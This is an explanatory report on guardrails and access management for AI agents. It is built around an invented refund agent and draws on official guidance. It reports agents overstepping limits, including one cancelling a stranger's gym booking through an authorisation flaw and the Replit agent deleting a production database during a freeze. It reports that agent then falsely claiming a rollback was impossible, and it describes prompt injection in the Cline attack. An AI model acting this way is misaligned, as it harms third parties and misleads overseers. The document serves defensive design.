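# Guardrails for AI agents: adding technical, organisational and governance controls to identity and access management

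## How access management works, and what it leaves open when the user is an AI agent

Identity and access management (IAM) is the set of policies and systems an organisation uses to establish who or what is making a request to its computers and to decide what that person or program may access. Organisations built it for employees and for programs whose every step a developer had written in advance. They now also use it for AI agents, in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools with limited human supervision. IAM controls what an agent can access, but it doesn't determine whether anybody wanted the agent to take a given action. Organisations try to fill this gap with guardrails, which are controls that prevent, limit, detect or reverse certain actions of an agent.

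Official definitions of an agent agree on most of this. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes agents as systems that can make decisions and act on them with limited human supervision, in pursuit of complex goals. It excludes language models that only answer from their training data. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the usual parts: a language model, tools, outside sources of data, a memory and some way of planning. The tools are what allow the model to do more than write text.

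### One refund, step by step

For example, an invented retailer has an AI support agent that handles 1,000 customer tickets a day, 300 of which end in a refund. Of those refunds, 285 are for less than $200 and average $40, for a total of $11,400 a day. The other 15 are each above $200 and total more than $3,000, so 5% of the refunds account for over a fifth of the money refunded. The agent has four tools, which let it read orders, issue refunds, send emails and edit customer records.

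A customer writes that her $40 kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. Then:

1. An ordinary program that surrounds the model, often called the harness, assembles an input. It contains the retailer's standing instructions, the customer's message and a description of the four tools.
2. The model produces text. The text is a tool call, meaning a request to another program: here, the name of the order-reading tool and an order number.
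3. The harness recognises the format, attaches the agent's credential and sends the request to the order system, which checks the credential and returns the order.
4. The harness adds the order to the input and runs the model again. The new output is a call to the refund tool, with the order number and the amount, $40.
5. The payments service checks the credential, finds that its holder may issue refunds, and sends the money back to the customer's card.
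6. One more run of the model produces an email that tells her so.

Booth and colleagues show the same loop in their diagram of an agent at work, where the agent fetches tools and data for the model several times before returning a response.

The model only produces text, which other software turns into a payment, so a further program could inspect the request between steps 4 and 5. The payments service receives only a credential, an order number and an amount. The customer's message, her photograph of the kettle and the retailer's standing instructions stay in the harness, so the payments service can't take them into account when it accepts or refuses the payment.

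### Accounts, roles and tokens

The credential in step 3 identifies an account, which is a record in the IAM system to which the organisation attaches permissions. Both employees and programs have accounts, and a program's account is called a service account. The nightly job that copies sales figures into a spreadsheet has a service account, and so does the refund agent.

Authentication is the check that a person or program is who or what it claims to be. A person types a password and confirms on a phone. A program presents a secret key or a certificate. Authorisation comes afterwards, and it is the decision whether this identified person or program may perform this action on this resource. One can write it as a function with four inputs and two possible outputs:

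decision (subject, action, resource, circumstances) → allow or deny

Organisations define that function in two main ways. With roles, an administrator groups permissions under a name such as "support worker" and assigns the role to accounts. The function returns "allow" if any of the subject's roles includes the action. With attributes, the rule tests properties of the request, such as whether the amount is below $200, the order is less than 60 days old, or the account belongs to the European branch. Roles are easier to administer but less precise. A role can grant refunds but can't easily limit them to orders that have arrived. Booth and colleagues consider Next Generation Access Control, an attribute-based standard, suitable for agents, partly because it allows policies to change in response to events.

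Sending a permanent secret with every request would be risky, so systems use access tokens. The agent authenticates once to a central server, which issues a token, a usually short-lived digital credential that records what its holder may do. The agent then presents the token with each tool call. OAuth is the common standard for this, and Booth and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting models to tools, relies on it. In the simplest form, a token works for whoever holds it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against keeping keys unchanged for long periods, or sharing one key among several agents, which lets a thief with the key act as any of them.

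The standard rule for how much an account should be able to do is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. It holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. They meant it to guard against accidents as much as attacks. A program with few privileges can do little damage when it goes wrong, and anyone investigating the damage has fewer programs to suspect. Saltzer and Schroeder compared the rule to the military practice of "need to know".

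The same paper recommends checking every access and treating with suspicion any system that remembers an earlier "allow" to save time. A scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance shows why this advice is still relevant. An agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information, much like the retailer's agent. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker then takes over the component. Because the agent keeps using its stored authorisation decisions, the attacker can call sensitive account functions that should need a fresh check each time, and then reach the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

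Least privilege is worth applying to the refund agent, but it soon reaches its limit. The retailer can let the agent edit a customer's delivery address and block its access to her date of birth. It can also withhold permission to delete orders, since no ticket requires that. But it can't withhold permission to issue refunds, because that is the agent's job. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice would rule out letting the agent handle money at all. Many organisations will decide otherwise, and their difficulties will start with the permissions that remain after they apply least privilege.

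### Authorised refunds that nobody wanted

Of the retailer's 1,000 daily tickets, 300 should end in a refund and 700 should not, but the agent has the same permission for all of them. Suppose it misreads 2 percent of the 700, perhaps by mistaking a question about the returns policy for a request to return something, and issues 14 extra refunds a day. At $40 each, the retailer loses $560 a day, or about $204,000 a year. Each of these refunds carries a valid token from an account with the right role, so the access log will show 314 authorised refunds and no errors.

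Attribute rules help with part of this. They can require that a refund not exceed the price the customer paid, that the order has arrived, and that nobody has refunded it already. This would catch a decimal slip that turns a $19 refund into a $190 one, which a plain $200 limit would allow. But no field in the order system records whether the kettle was cracked, or whether the customer would have preferred a replacement. People can write down only some of what they intend as attributes in advance, and the rest exists only in the conversation or in someone's head.

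IAM is not designed to judge a user's intent, and a human support worker with the same role could issue the same 14 bad refunds. But companies don't rely on access rights to keep employees sensible. They train and supervise them, and sometimes dismiss them. An employee who has already handled forty tickets also tends to notice when something is odd about the next one. The Australian Signals Directorate observes that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always carry over to agents. When a company gives an employee's role to an agent, the agent gets the same permissions without many of these safeguards.

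An agent can also cause harm without misreading its instructions. In an example from the guidance, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. Uptime improves, but the system becomes less secure. This is called specification gaming, where the result satisfies the goal as written but defeats its purpose. An agent that maintains servers may well need permission to change update settings, so an access check would not block the change.

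### The confused deputy

In the refund example so far, the agent tries to do roughly what the customer wants but gets it wrong. A different problem arises when the requester wants something that the agent has permission to access but the requester does not.

Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The system's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which he had no permission to write to. The compiler did have permission, so it overwrote the bills with debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and correctly found them sufficient, so the bills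 were overwritten without a stolen password or a faulty check. A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the requester and is led by the request to misuse it.

The retailer's agent is always in the compiler's position. Its account can read every order because any customer may write in about an order. A man might give the agent his former partner's order number and ask where the parcel is going. The shop's website would refuse him because his login covers only his own orders, but the agent's login covers hers too. The order system cannot distinguish the agent's lookup from a legitimate one.

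Something similar happens in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario of an agent that installs software patches and has write access across the file system. An insider asks it to apply the security patch on all machines and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the privileged IT group and could not have deleted the logs himself. In another of the agency's scenarios, a procurement agent that approves payments carries out harmful actions under a trusted identity, so the audit log looks legitimate to anyone who investigates later, and people notice the harm late.

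An attacker doesn't need to be a user of the agent. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a blog post by Grith about an attack that involved Cline, an AI coding assistant. On 28 January someone opened an issue (a public bug report) with a title that resembled a performance report but contained an instruction to install a package from a particular repository. When an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction, this is called prompt injection. The attacker used several other vulnerabilities to get the malicious package into the nightly release process and out to users as an official update. Grith's post calls the episode "the supply chain equivalent of confused deputy", which seems right, although the user in Hardy's example had an account.

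### Harm from permitted steps

An access check evaluates each request separately. It tests whether the agent is permitted to perform that action, but any damage may depend on the whole sequence of actions.

Suppose the retailer's customer record includes the bank account that receives refunds. The agent can have legitimate reasons to edit that field, since customers change banks, and to refund a broken kettle. But if it edits the field because of a message from an impostor and then issues a refund, the money goes to the impostor, even though an administrator would have approved each request in isolation. A limit on refund size has a similar weakness. A $200 limit catches a $600 refund but not four refunds of $150, unless some program adds them up.

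Accountants have long used separation of duties to keep one person from holding a dangerous combination of permissions. For example, the clerk who registers a new supplier isn't the clerk who pays it. An agent that holds all four of the retailer's tools under one service account removes that separation. The retailer may never have decided to remove it, but it gave the agent every permission that any support worker had ever needed.

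Reviewing the combinations in advance isn't practical either. Four tools allow 1,024 different sequences in a five-step run and just over a million in a ten-step run, not counting the different amounts, addresses and order numbers. Most of these are harmless or pointless, but the Australian Signals Directorate is concerned that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, and so turn a minor error into a major one.

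### Why fixed programs are easier to contain

All of these problems are older than language models, and Hardy's compiler was very different from an AI agent. But the way agents work makes the problems harder to manage.

A developer can list what a fixed program does by reading it. If the old refund script makes two calls when a warehouse worker scans a returned parcel, least privilege means permission to make only those two calls. Nobody can write such a list for an agent, because the model chooses each step at run time based on its input. Booth and colleagues ask, without answering, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". If the retailer grants only the permissions the agent used during a trial week, some unusual but proper ticket will fail later. The retailer could instead grant everything the agent might conceivably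 need. The organisation in the procurement scenario granted broad permissions to reduce friction, and reviewed them only once, at deployment.

Because agents work fast, their mistakes can grow quickly. At one refund every five seconds, which software can easily manage, an agent that had gone wrong would pay out the equivalent of the retailer's 285 small refunds, $11,400 in total, in under 24 minutes. A support worker making the same mistake would need days to issue that many, and would probably mention it to a colleague.

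The last reason, which was behind the Cline attack, is that a language model receives the retailer's instructions and the customer's message as one stretch of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which sentences have authority. Any email, web page or order note that the agent reads can therefore change what it does next with its permissions. A fixed program, by contrast, treats a customer's message as characters to store or display. An attacker might be able to use any text an agent reads, whereas in Hardy's case the attacker had to find the one place where the compiler accepted a file name.

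### The gym booking

In April 2026, an AI agent got past somebody else's access controls while running an errand for its owner, Andrew Bird, who works in the AI industry in Melbourne, Australia. According to Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report, he used OpenClaw, software that lets people set an AI model tasks by chat message, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. He had already used it for his email, calendar and restaurant bookings. The case became widely known in August, after ABC News reported it.

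Bird wanted a place in a pilates class that tended to fill up. The agent found that the gym's software accepted bookings months ahead, well beyond the period the gym allows, and made such bookings. Bird was also fourth on a waiting list. According to The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), he asked whether he could move higher; according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked the agent to move him up. Only the second is a request to act. He did not mention other members in either version. The agent tested whether it could cancel the place of the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation went through. In a message quoted in Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, the agent reported "zero authorization checks on cancelling other people's reservations" and told Bird he was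 now third. He told it to reverse the cancellation, but it couldn't.

The gym's rules did not let one person cancel another's reservation, but its software did, because it accepted a cancellation without checking that the reservation belonged to the person cancelling it. Gulf News' *Who is responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that specialists call this weakness broken object level authorisation. In terms of the four-input function above, the software considered the action but ignored the resource. The flaw is ordinary, and a person with some technical skill could have exploited it. It is new, however, for a man who only wanted to go to pilates to benefit from such a flaw without looking for one.

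Bird's own side also had no check between the model's proposal to cancel a stranger's place and the request that cancelled it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in a statement the day after the ABC report, recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they involve third-party services or other users, and this action involved both. Engadget's writer wonders how Bird could have been more careful, short of asking for a gym class "without hacking anything". The complaint is fair, because users can't list every harmful action in advance. That is a good reason to put the check on the cancellation rather than rely on the wording of the user's instructions.

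The evidence for this is thinner than the coverage suggests. It comes from Bird's own account and the messages he says the agent sent. He has since deleted his blog post and declined to speak to the BBC, and neither Anthropic nor the maker of the booking software had responded to requests for comment when Engadget wrote about it. The Australian Signals Directorate's statement takes its facts from ABC News, so it isn't independent confirmation. The story is easier to believe because it is technically unremarkable, but the details of who asked for what depend on Bird's memory.

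### The Replit database

The evidence is better for an incident in July 2025, in which an agent did damage without exploiting a flaw in anyone's access controls. Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was using Replit, a platform on which people build applications by describing them to an AI agent ("vibe coding"). He was building an app around a database of business contacts for SaaStr, his community for people in the software industry. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* gives the first-hand account. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the production database (the live version, not a development copy), which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

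Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and by SaaStr's count he had repeated his instructions in eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands against live data. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) also places the deletion during the freeze.

All of those commands were authorised. Replit at the time used a single database for preview, testing and production, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains, and the agent had direct access to it. Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the model's input. Such text changes how likely the model is to produce particular outputs, but has no effect on what the database will accept. SaaStr concedes that its team had never imagined that the databases were the same, and adds that Replit's design made it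 impossible to enforce a real freeze.

Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. This episode has drawn less attention than the agent's supposed confession. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and had made a "catastrophic failure of judgment". Those statements are poor evidence about the cause, because the agent had just given a false account of something Lemkin could check, and there's no reason to trust it more on something he couldn't. The false claim about the rollback was more dangerous than the confession, since by SaaStr's account it nearly prevented the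 recovery. SaaStr also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

The damage was probably less serious than it looked from the headlines. The records were recovered, and Heise online reports that Lemkin himself said the deleted data were real but the app was a demonstration, and that he had lost around 100 hours of work.

Several controls were missing, and the most important was the conventional separation of development and production databases. If the agent's account had reached only a development database, the same commands would have destroyed only a copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced this separation within 72 hours, according to SaaStr, along with easier restoration and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making any. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Replit's documentation, in *Development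 and production*, now states that a published app gets a production database separate from the one users build with. This separation applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, and it doesn't require understanding why a language model behaves as it does.

This remedy also has limited use. A coding agent can do most of its work on a copy, and a person can move the result across later, but the retailer's agent has to issue refunds in the live payments system for customers to receive the money. Even if the retailer carefully restricts the agent's other permissions, the agent will still have live access to refunds, and somebody will have to specify which uses of that access are acceptable and what should happen when a request falls outside them.

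## What counts as a guardrail, and how to turn a principle into one

Security specialists and policymakers use "guardrail" in at least two senses. In the narrow sense, a guardrail is a filter on the text that a language model reads or writes. In the wide sense, it is any control on what an agent does, whether a program, a support manager or a board of directors applies it. The difference matters to the retailer because a text filter could approve the agent's email about a refund without checking the payment.

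### Filters on text and controls on actions

*From Guardrails to Governance* (Parwani, 2026), an article on the site of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, explains where the narrow sense of "guardrail" came from. Companies first used language models as assistants that answered questions. The main risk was what the assistant might say, so they filtered injected instructions out of the input and unsafe or confidential text out of the output. Parwani says that guardrails were designed to "evaluate language — not govern operations". He would keep these filters and add a separate layer between the model and its tools, which he calls "governance". This layer intercepts each tool call and checks whether the agent may use that system and perform that operation, whether the values are within bounds, and whether current circumstances allow it.

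Parwani is right that a filter on conversation can't authorise a payment, but his use of "governance" for a program that intercepts tool calls is less helpful. The word ordinarily refers to what boards, managers and regulators decide, and using it for the program as well makes it harder to discuss who decided what the program should block.

Others use the word more widely. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, defines guardrails in its glossary as "technical constraints or policies designed to ensure AI agents operate safely" and within intended limits. South distinguishes them from conventional access management because they govern how an agent uses the access it already has. For example, if an agent has permission to query a customer database and retrieves records to summarise, a guardrail can mask personal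 details before the records reach the model. This guardrail filters what the model reads in order to control what happens to the data.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend "guardrails and hard constraints, such as deny lists and API-level safety policies". A deny list is a list of forbidden actions, and an API is the interface one program uses to make requests of another, so both examples concern actions rather than wording. The agencies also recommend software that detects unusual behaviour and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before the first agent starts them.

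Singapore's government uses the word "guardrail" in several ways. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists guardrails, access controls and human approvals as three types of control, which would mean that a manager's approval isn't a guardrail. The launch statement from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes an approach to AI "where guardrails are put in place, while providing space for innovation". There the word seems to cover national policy as a whole.

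The wide sense of "guardrail" suits an organisation that already has access controls and wants to add to them, because an agent does its damage through tool calls, and the best remedy may be a second signature, a spending cap or a weekly review. But it needs a limit, or any good intention would count. A guardrail is therefore a specific control that prevents, limits, detects or reverses certain actions of an agent, with a stated place where it applies and someone responsible for it. Text filters and access permissions can both qualify.

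There are three kinds of control:

- Technical controls run in software. For example, a program refuses any refund larger than the price the customer paid.
- Organisational controls are things that staff do as part of their jobs, such as reading a sample of yesterday's refunds.
- Governance controls are decisions by people with authority over the agent about what it may do at all, who answers for it, and when to reconsider.

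A single rule often needs all three kinds of control. If the retailer wants a person to check large refunds, the finance director has to choose the amount, a program has to hold any refund above that amount, and a manager has to be on duty to check it.

### Why a principle is not yet a guardrail

A principle is a general statement of what AI should be or respect. The best-known set comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, which adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The five principles concern inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Endorsing all five would not stop the retailer's agent from issuing the same 14 mistaken refunds.

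Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, examined this problem in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He noticed that statements of AI ethics had come to resemble the principles of medical ethics, and he questioned whether principles would work as well for software developers as they do for doctors. He found four differences. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a duty, whereas developers mostly answer to an employer. Medicine also has a long professional history from which doctors learn what good conduct looks like, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that can punish doctors who ignore those principles.

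An organisation can do more by itself about the missing method than about the other differences. Suppose the retailer commits to "human oversight" of refunds. One manager takes this to mean that a person approves all 300 refunds a day, and another that somebody reads a monthly report. Both can say in good faith that they follow the principle, although the first arrangement would stop a mistaken refund and the second would reveal it weeks later. IMDA likewise acknowledges that transparency, accountability and fairness still apply but "need to be translated in practice for agents".

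There is a simple test of whether somebody has finished the translation. The written rule should state:

1. the action it covers,
2. the condition under which it applies,
3. the place where something or someone enforces it,
4. the person responsible for it, and
5. the evidence it leaves.

The principle "People stay in control of refunds" states at most an action. A more specific rule would have the payments check hold any refund above $200 until the duty manager accepts or refuses it, with the support manager responsible for the arrangement. A log would record the decision, the duty manager's name and the time, so an outsider could check a month later whether the retailer had followed the rule.

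Jason Lemkin's code freeze at Replit fails the third item of the test because nothing at the database enforced it. A rule can pass without software. For example, if the finance director must decide every quarter whether the agent keeps its permission to issue refunds, the place where the rule is enforced is a meeting, and the evidence is the minutes.

But a rule can pass the test and still be bad, which is the main reason to keep principles. Suppose the retailer refuses refunds to anyone who opened an account in the past 30 days. The rule is precise and easy to enforce, and it might well reduce fraud. It would also deny refunds to honest new customers whose kettles arrive broken. The five items don't cover that problem, so someone has to judge the rule against the principle of fairness.

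People also need principles for cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. For example, a woman might ask about an order her mother placed shortly before dying. A rule that customers may discuss only their own orders, written with inquisitive former partners in mind, would turn her away. The software should still refuse, since it can't tell a daughter from a former partner, but it should pass the ticket to a support worker, who can weigh the mother's privacy against decent treatment of the daughter. More generally, IMDA recommends denying an action by default when an agent attempts something new for which the organisation has no approval policy. Mittelstadt objects only to relying on principles alone, so the objection doesn't apply to this use of them.

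### From a list of actions to a choice of controls

Turning a principle into a guardrail is easier when you start with the agent's actions. Someone who starts with a refund the agent can issue, for example, soon has to ask who is accountable for it, a question that people can miss when they discuss accountability in general. The procedure is to list the agent's actions, trace each one's effects on other systems and people, rate the harm and how easily anyone could reverse it, and then choose a control.

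The list should contain actions, not tools. A tool that edits customer records, for instance, can change a delivery address or a bank account, and these changes carry very different risks. A $40 refund and a $600 refund should also have separate lines.

Tracing the effects means following each action past the system that carries it out. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which an agent invents a stock figure and later steps order too much or too little because of it. The retailer could have a similar problem if its stock system counts every refunded item as returned. The 14 mistaken refunds a day go to customers who still have their goods, so after a week the system would show 98 items that aren't in the warehouse. Other customers would buy them, wait, and write in to complain, and some of those tickets would end in refunds too. Only someone who traced the refunds as far as the stock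 count would think of the remedy, which is to leave the agent as it is and have the stock system count an item as returned when a warehouse worker scans the parcel.

IMDA suggests basing the rating on how much error the business can tolerate in that area, whether the agent handles sensitive data or outside systems, and whether it can change data or only read it. An action may be hard to reverse even if the software has an undo button, because the action can create obligations to others, such as a contract or a sale. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled at the wrong time, but it can't retrieve an email from a customer's inbox. The Australian Signals Directorate considers likelihood as well as impact and reversibility.

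Whether an agent can change data or only read it is a useful first guide to how much harm it can do, but this distinction can mislead. A read-only agent can't corrupt a database, but it could tell a woman's former partner where her parcel is going. That is worse than a mistaken refund, and nobody can reverse it.

The retailer should also account for volume by rating both a single action and the most harm the agent could do by repeating it for an hour. One mistaken $40 refund is trivial and would be rated low risk on its own, but a malfunctioning agent that issued one every five seconds would pay out $28,800 in an hour.

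IMDA reports how Dayos, which sells AI automation for business software, used such ratings when it replaced its own system for internal IT requests with an agent. Dayos first scored every type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Based on these scores, the agent handles about 60 percent of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, subject to regular audits of a sample. For another 30 percent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes and new software releases.

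This is a sensible design, but the case is weak evidence that it works. Dayos supplied it about its own product, and it reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rate. The rating for access requests is also doubtful. They are in the lowest tier because the company can supposedly reverse everything in it. An administrator can withdraw access from the wrong person, but that person will still know what they read before the audit.

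Once the ratings exist, the choice of control depends mostly on what the job requires. If the agent never needs an action, or needs it so rarely that a person could take over, the retailer should prevent it. If the job requires the action but the harm grows with its size or how often the agent does it, the retailer can limit it. If no written condition separates good uses from bad ones, as with cracked kettles, someone has to detect the bad ones afterwards. Reversal works for actions whose old state can be restored, if someone saves that state and notices the error in time.

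The retailer can usually estimate how much extra work prevention will create for staff. If six customers a day want to change their bank details and each call takes five minutes, taking this task away from the agent adds half an hour a day to a support worker's workload. Taking away refunds would mean that people handled 300 more tickets a day.

### The refund agent's guardrails

The table applies the procedure to the four tools. The $200 threshold is provisional. The refund rules use a customer's total over 30 days, so four refunds of $150 in that period now count as $600.

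| Action | Harm, and whether anyone can reverse it | Guardrail and condition | Where it applies | Who is responsible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | High, because a stranger may learn an address; irreversible | Prevent: return the order only if it belongs to the customer who opened the ticket | Order system | Head of customer data | Ticket, customer and order number of each lookup |
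| Issue a refund that keeps the customer's 30-day total at $200 or less | Low for one, high for hundreds; partly reversible | Limit: pay no more than the price paid, once per item, and at most 40 refunds an hour | Check in front of the payments service | Payments manager | Amount, order and result of each check |
| Issue a refund that takes the total above $200 | Medium; partly reversible | Limit: hold the payment until the duty manager accepts or refuses it | Check in front of the payments service | Support manager | Duty manager's name, decision and time |
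| Issue any refund | As above | Detect: a support worker reads the tickets behind 20 random refunds a day | Support team's daily routine | Support manager | Reviewer's finding on each ticket |
| Send an email | Medium, because the customer may rely on it; irreversible | Limit: send only to the address on the account, and take refund amounts from the payment record | Email service | Support manager | Copy of the email and payment number |
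| Change a delivery address | Medium; reversible until the parcel leaves | Reverse: save the old address, notify the customer, and accept no change after dispatch | Customer database | Head of customer data | Old and new address, ticket number |
| Change the bank account for refunds | High; hard to reverse | Prevent: refuse the agent, and have a support worker phone the customer | IAM system | Payments manager | Refused request and note of the call |

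The retailer's 300 refunds a day average 12 or 13 an hour, so an hourly cap of 40 leaves room for a busy evening. If the agent malfunctions, the cap reduces the most it can pay out in an hour from $28,800 to $1,600, assuming refunds of $40 each. Even if every refund were $200, the hourly loss would be at most $8,000. The cap does not prevent the 14 mistaken refunds, which arrive at an ordinary pace and look like all the others.

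The daily sample is meant to detect those mistakes. With 14 mistakes among each day's 314 refunds, a random sample of 20 will include at least one on about 60 percent of days. If the reviewer recognises mistakes on sight, the chance of finding at least one within five days is about 99 percent. The retailer would learn within a week that its agent misreads questions about the returns policy, after losing a few thousand dollars instead of $204,000 in a year. It would not recover most of the individual refunds, and somebody would still have to correct the cause of the error.

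In the table, "human oversight" becomes three rules: a manager decides on large refunds, a support worker reads a sample of conversations, and another support worker phones customers who want to change their bank details. Each rule uses a person where one can add something. The support worker on the phone can ask questions that an impostor may not be able to answer, and the one reading the sample can read the whole of each conversation.

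The column of job titles is not enough to ensure "accountability". If a payments manager resigns in March, the agent could still be issuing refunds in June under a rule that nobody looks after. The retailer can enforce the principle by keeping a register of who is responsible for each permission. If a permission has had no responsible person for five working days, the IAM system withdraws it from the agent. Support workers would then have to issue 300 refunds a day by hand, so the company would have a strong reason to fill the post. The head of support is responsible for the register, and its history provides the evidence.

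### Rules outside the model and instructions in its prompt

The check in front of the payments service determines whether the money moves. It would be easier for the retailer to write the whole table into the agent's prompt, meaning its standing instructions. But like Lemkin's freeze, a line such as "Never refund more than $200 without approval" would only make the unwanted refund less likely.

Suppose the model follows the instruction 99 times in 100. With 15 large refunds a day, about 55 a year would go out without approval. That may be tolerable for honest mistakes. But a fraudster can keep trying, and if each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63 percent. He can also improve his odds by rewording his message after each failure. The same messages have no effect on the external check as long as it works, because it reads only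 the amount and the customer's total.

Official guidance prefers enforced constraints to instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents "may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives", and it recommends constraints that agents cannot override. IMDA advises organisations to block a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. It notes that users write their prompts differently, so the protection from prompts varies.

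Cyber Sierra, a company in one of IMDA's cases, took this approach to an accuracy problem. It built an agent that fills in security questionnaires from a client's documents, and early versions relied on expired policies. The team labelled the documents with their versions and dates, instead of instructing the model to watch for expiry dates. The system then supplied only current documents, so the model had no expired policies to cite.

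A rule outside the model isn't always hard. If the agent can edit the settings file that holds the $200 limit, it can change the limit, perhaps to help a customer with a $230 claim. A second language model that reviews the first one's requests is also outside, but its judgement can be wrong, and a persuasive message might mislead both models. IMDA still considers model-based checks the most effective option for some risks that fixed rules can't define, such as harmful content that takes many forms. It recommends adding monitoring or human review wherever a limit is less reliable.

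Prompt instructions are still necessary for the same reason. No condition in the payments service can instruct the agent to ask for a photograph when a description of the damage is vague, or to offer a replacement before a refund. Good instructions would probably prevent more of the 14 mistakes than any limit in the table. But by the five-part test, an instruction isn't a guardrail until something outside the model checks whether the model followed it. The retailer should write instructions to make good behaviour common, and set the limits assuming the model will sometimes ignore those instructions.

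A system can enforce a hard rule only with the facts available to it. The payments check can compare an amount with a price because both are in its records. The first rule in the table is harder to enforce because the agent uses a single service account, from which the order system can't determine whose ticket the agent is working on.

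## Giving each agent its own identity and limited authority

In delegation, a person or agent gives another agent limited authority to act on their behalf. If the agent had its own identity and worked through delegation, the order system would have the missing information, because each request would identify both the agent and the customer.

### Three ways to log an agent in

The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it somebody's password. Suppose Priya, a support worker, lets the refund agent use her login. All of the agent's refunds would appear in the log under her name, and if she denied having issued one, nobody could prove otherwise. The agent could also open whatever Priya can, including her email and payslips.

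NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes this kind of credential sharing as already common at work and at home. It raises the same objection to agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's account. The post draws on public comments and conversations with people in the industry, so it is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but it has no figures on how often they see the problem.

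With a shared service account, agents don't have to act under Priya's identity. But if the retailer runs its refund, stock and marketing agents under one account, that account needs every permission that any of the three needs, so a fault in the marketing agent could cause it to issue refunds. The log would record the account but not which agent used it, and cancelling the credential would stop all three.

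With its own identity, the agent has an account that nobody else uses, and it receives authority from a user for each task. What it may do on the user's behalf is the overlap of three sets:

permitted actions = (what the user may do) ∩ (what the organisation allows this agent) ∩ (what the task needs)

Suppose the order system holds 500,000 orders, six of which belong to the customer with the cracked kettle. If the agent uses a service account and mistypes an order number, it could retrieve any of the 500,000. If it acts on her behalf, the same mistake can retrieve only one of her six orders or nothing.

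| | Whom the log names | How far a mistake can reach | What stops if the retailer cancels the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | The employee, even for the agent's actions | Everything the employee can open | The agent and the employee's own work |
| Shared service account | The account, but not which agent or for whom | Everything any agent on the account can open | Every agent on the account |
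| Own identity, acting for a user | Both the agent and the user | The overlap of the user's, the agent's and the task's permissions | That agent |

The last arrangement takes more work and is sometimes unavailable. South points out that agents operating a web browser click the same buttons as a person, so they bypass the controls on APIs and a website can hardly tell them from their users. The retailer's own website will have this problem when customers give their passwords to shopping agents. NIST considers such consumer cases harder than company ones, and says work on credentials that would tie a consumer's agent to its user is at an early stage.

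### Registering the agent

The retailer creates a record for the agent in its IAM system before issuing the agent any credential. The record contains a unique name ("refund-agent"), the agent's purpose, the systems it may use, a date on which the record expires unless someone renews it, and an owner. It should give the owner's name as well as their job title, so that the personnel system can raise an alert when that person leaves.

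South would add the underlying model, its version and its capabilities, so that other systems can use them when deciding what to allow. An agent may start handling tickets differently without any change by its developers, because the supplier has released a new model, and it would still have the same name and permissions. The retailer could suspend the record whenever the model version changes, until the owner has checked some test tickets.

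The retailer may run 20 copies of the agent at once on a busy evening. They can share a record and a set of permissions, but each copy needs its own number in the log. Otherwise, someone investigating a bad refund will know that the refund agent issued it, but not which copy, or what else that copy did.

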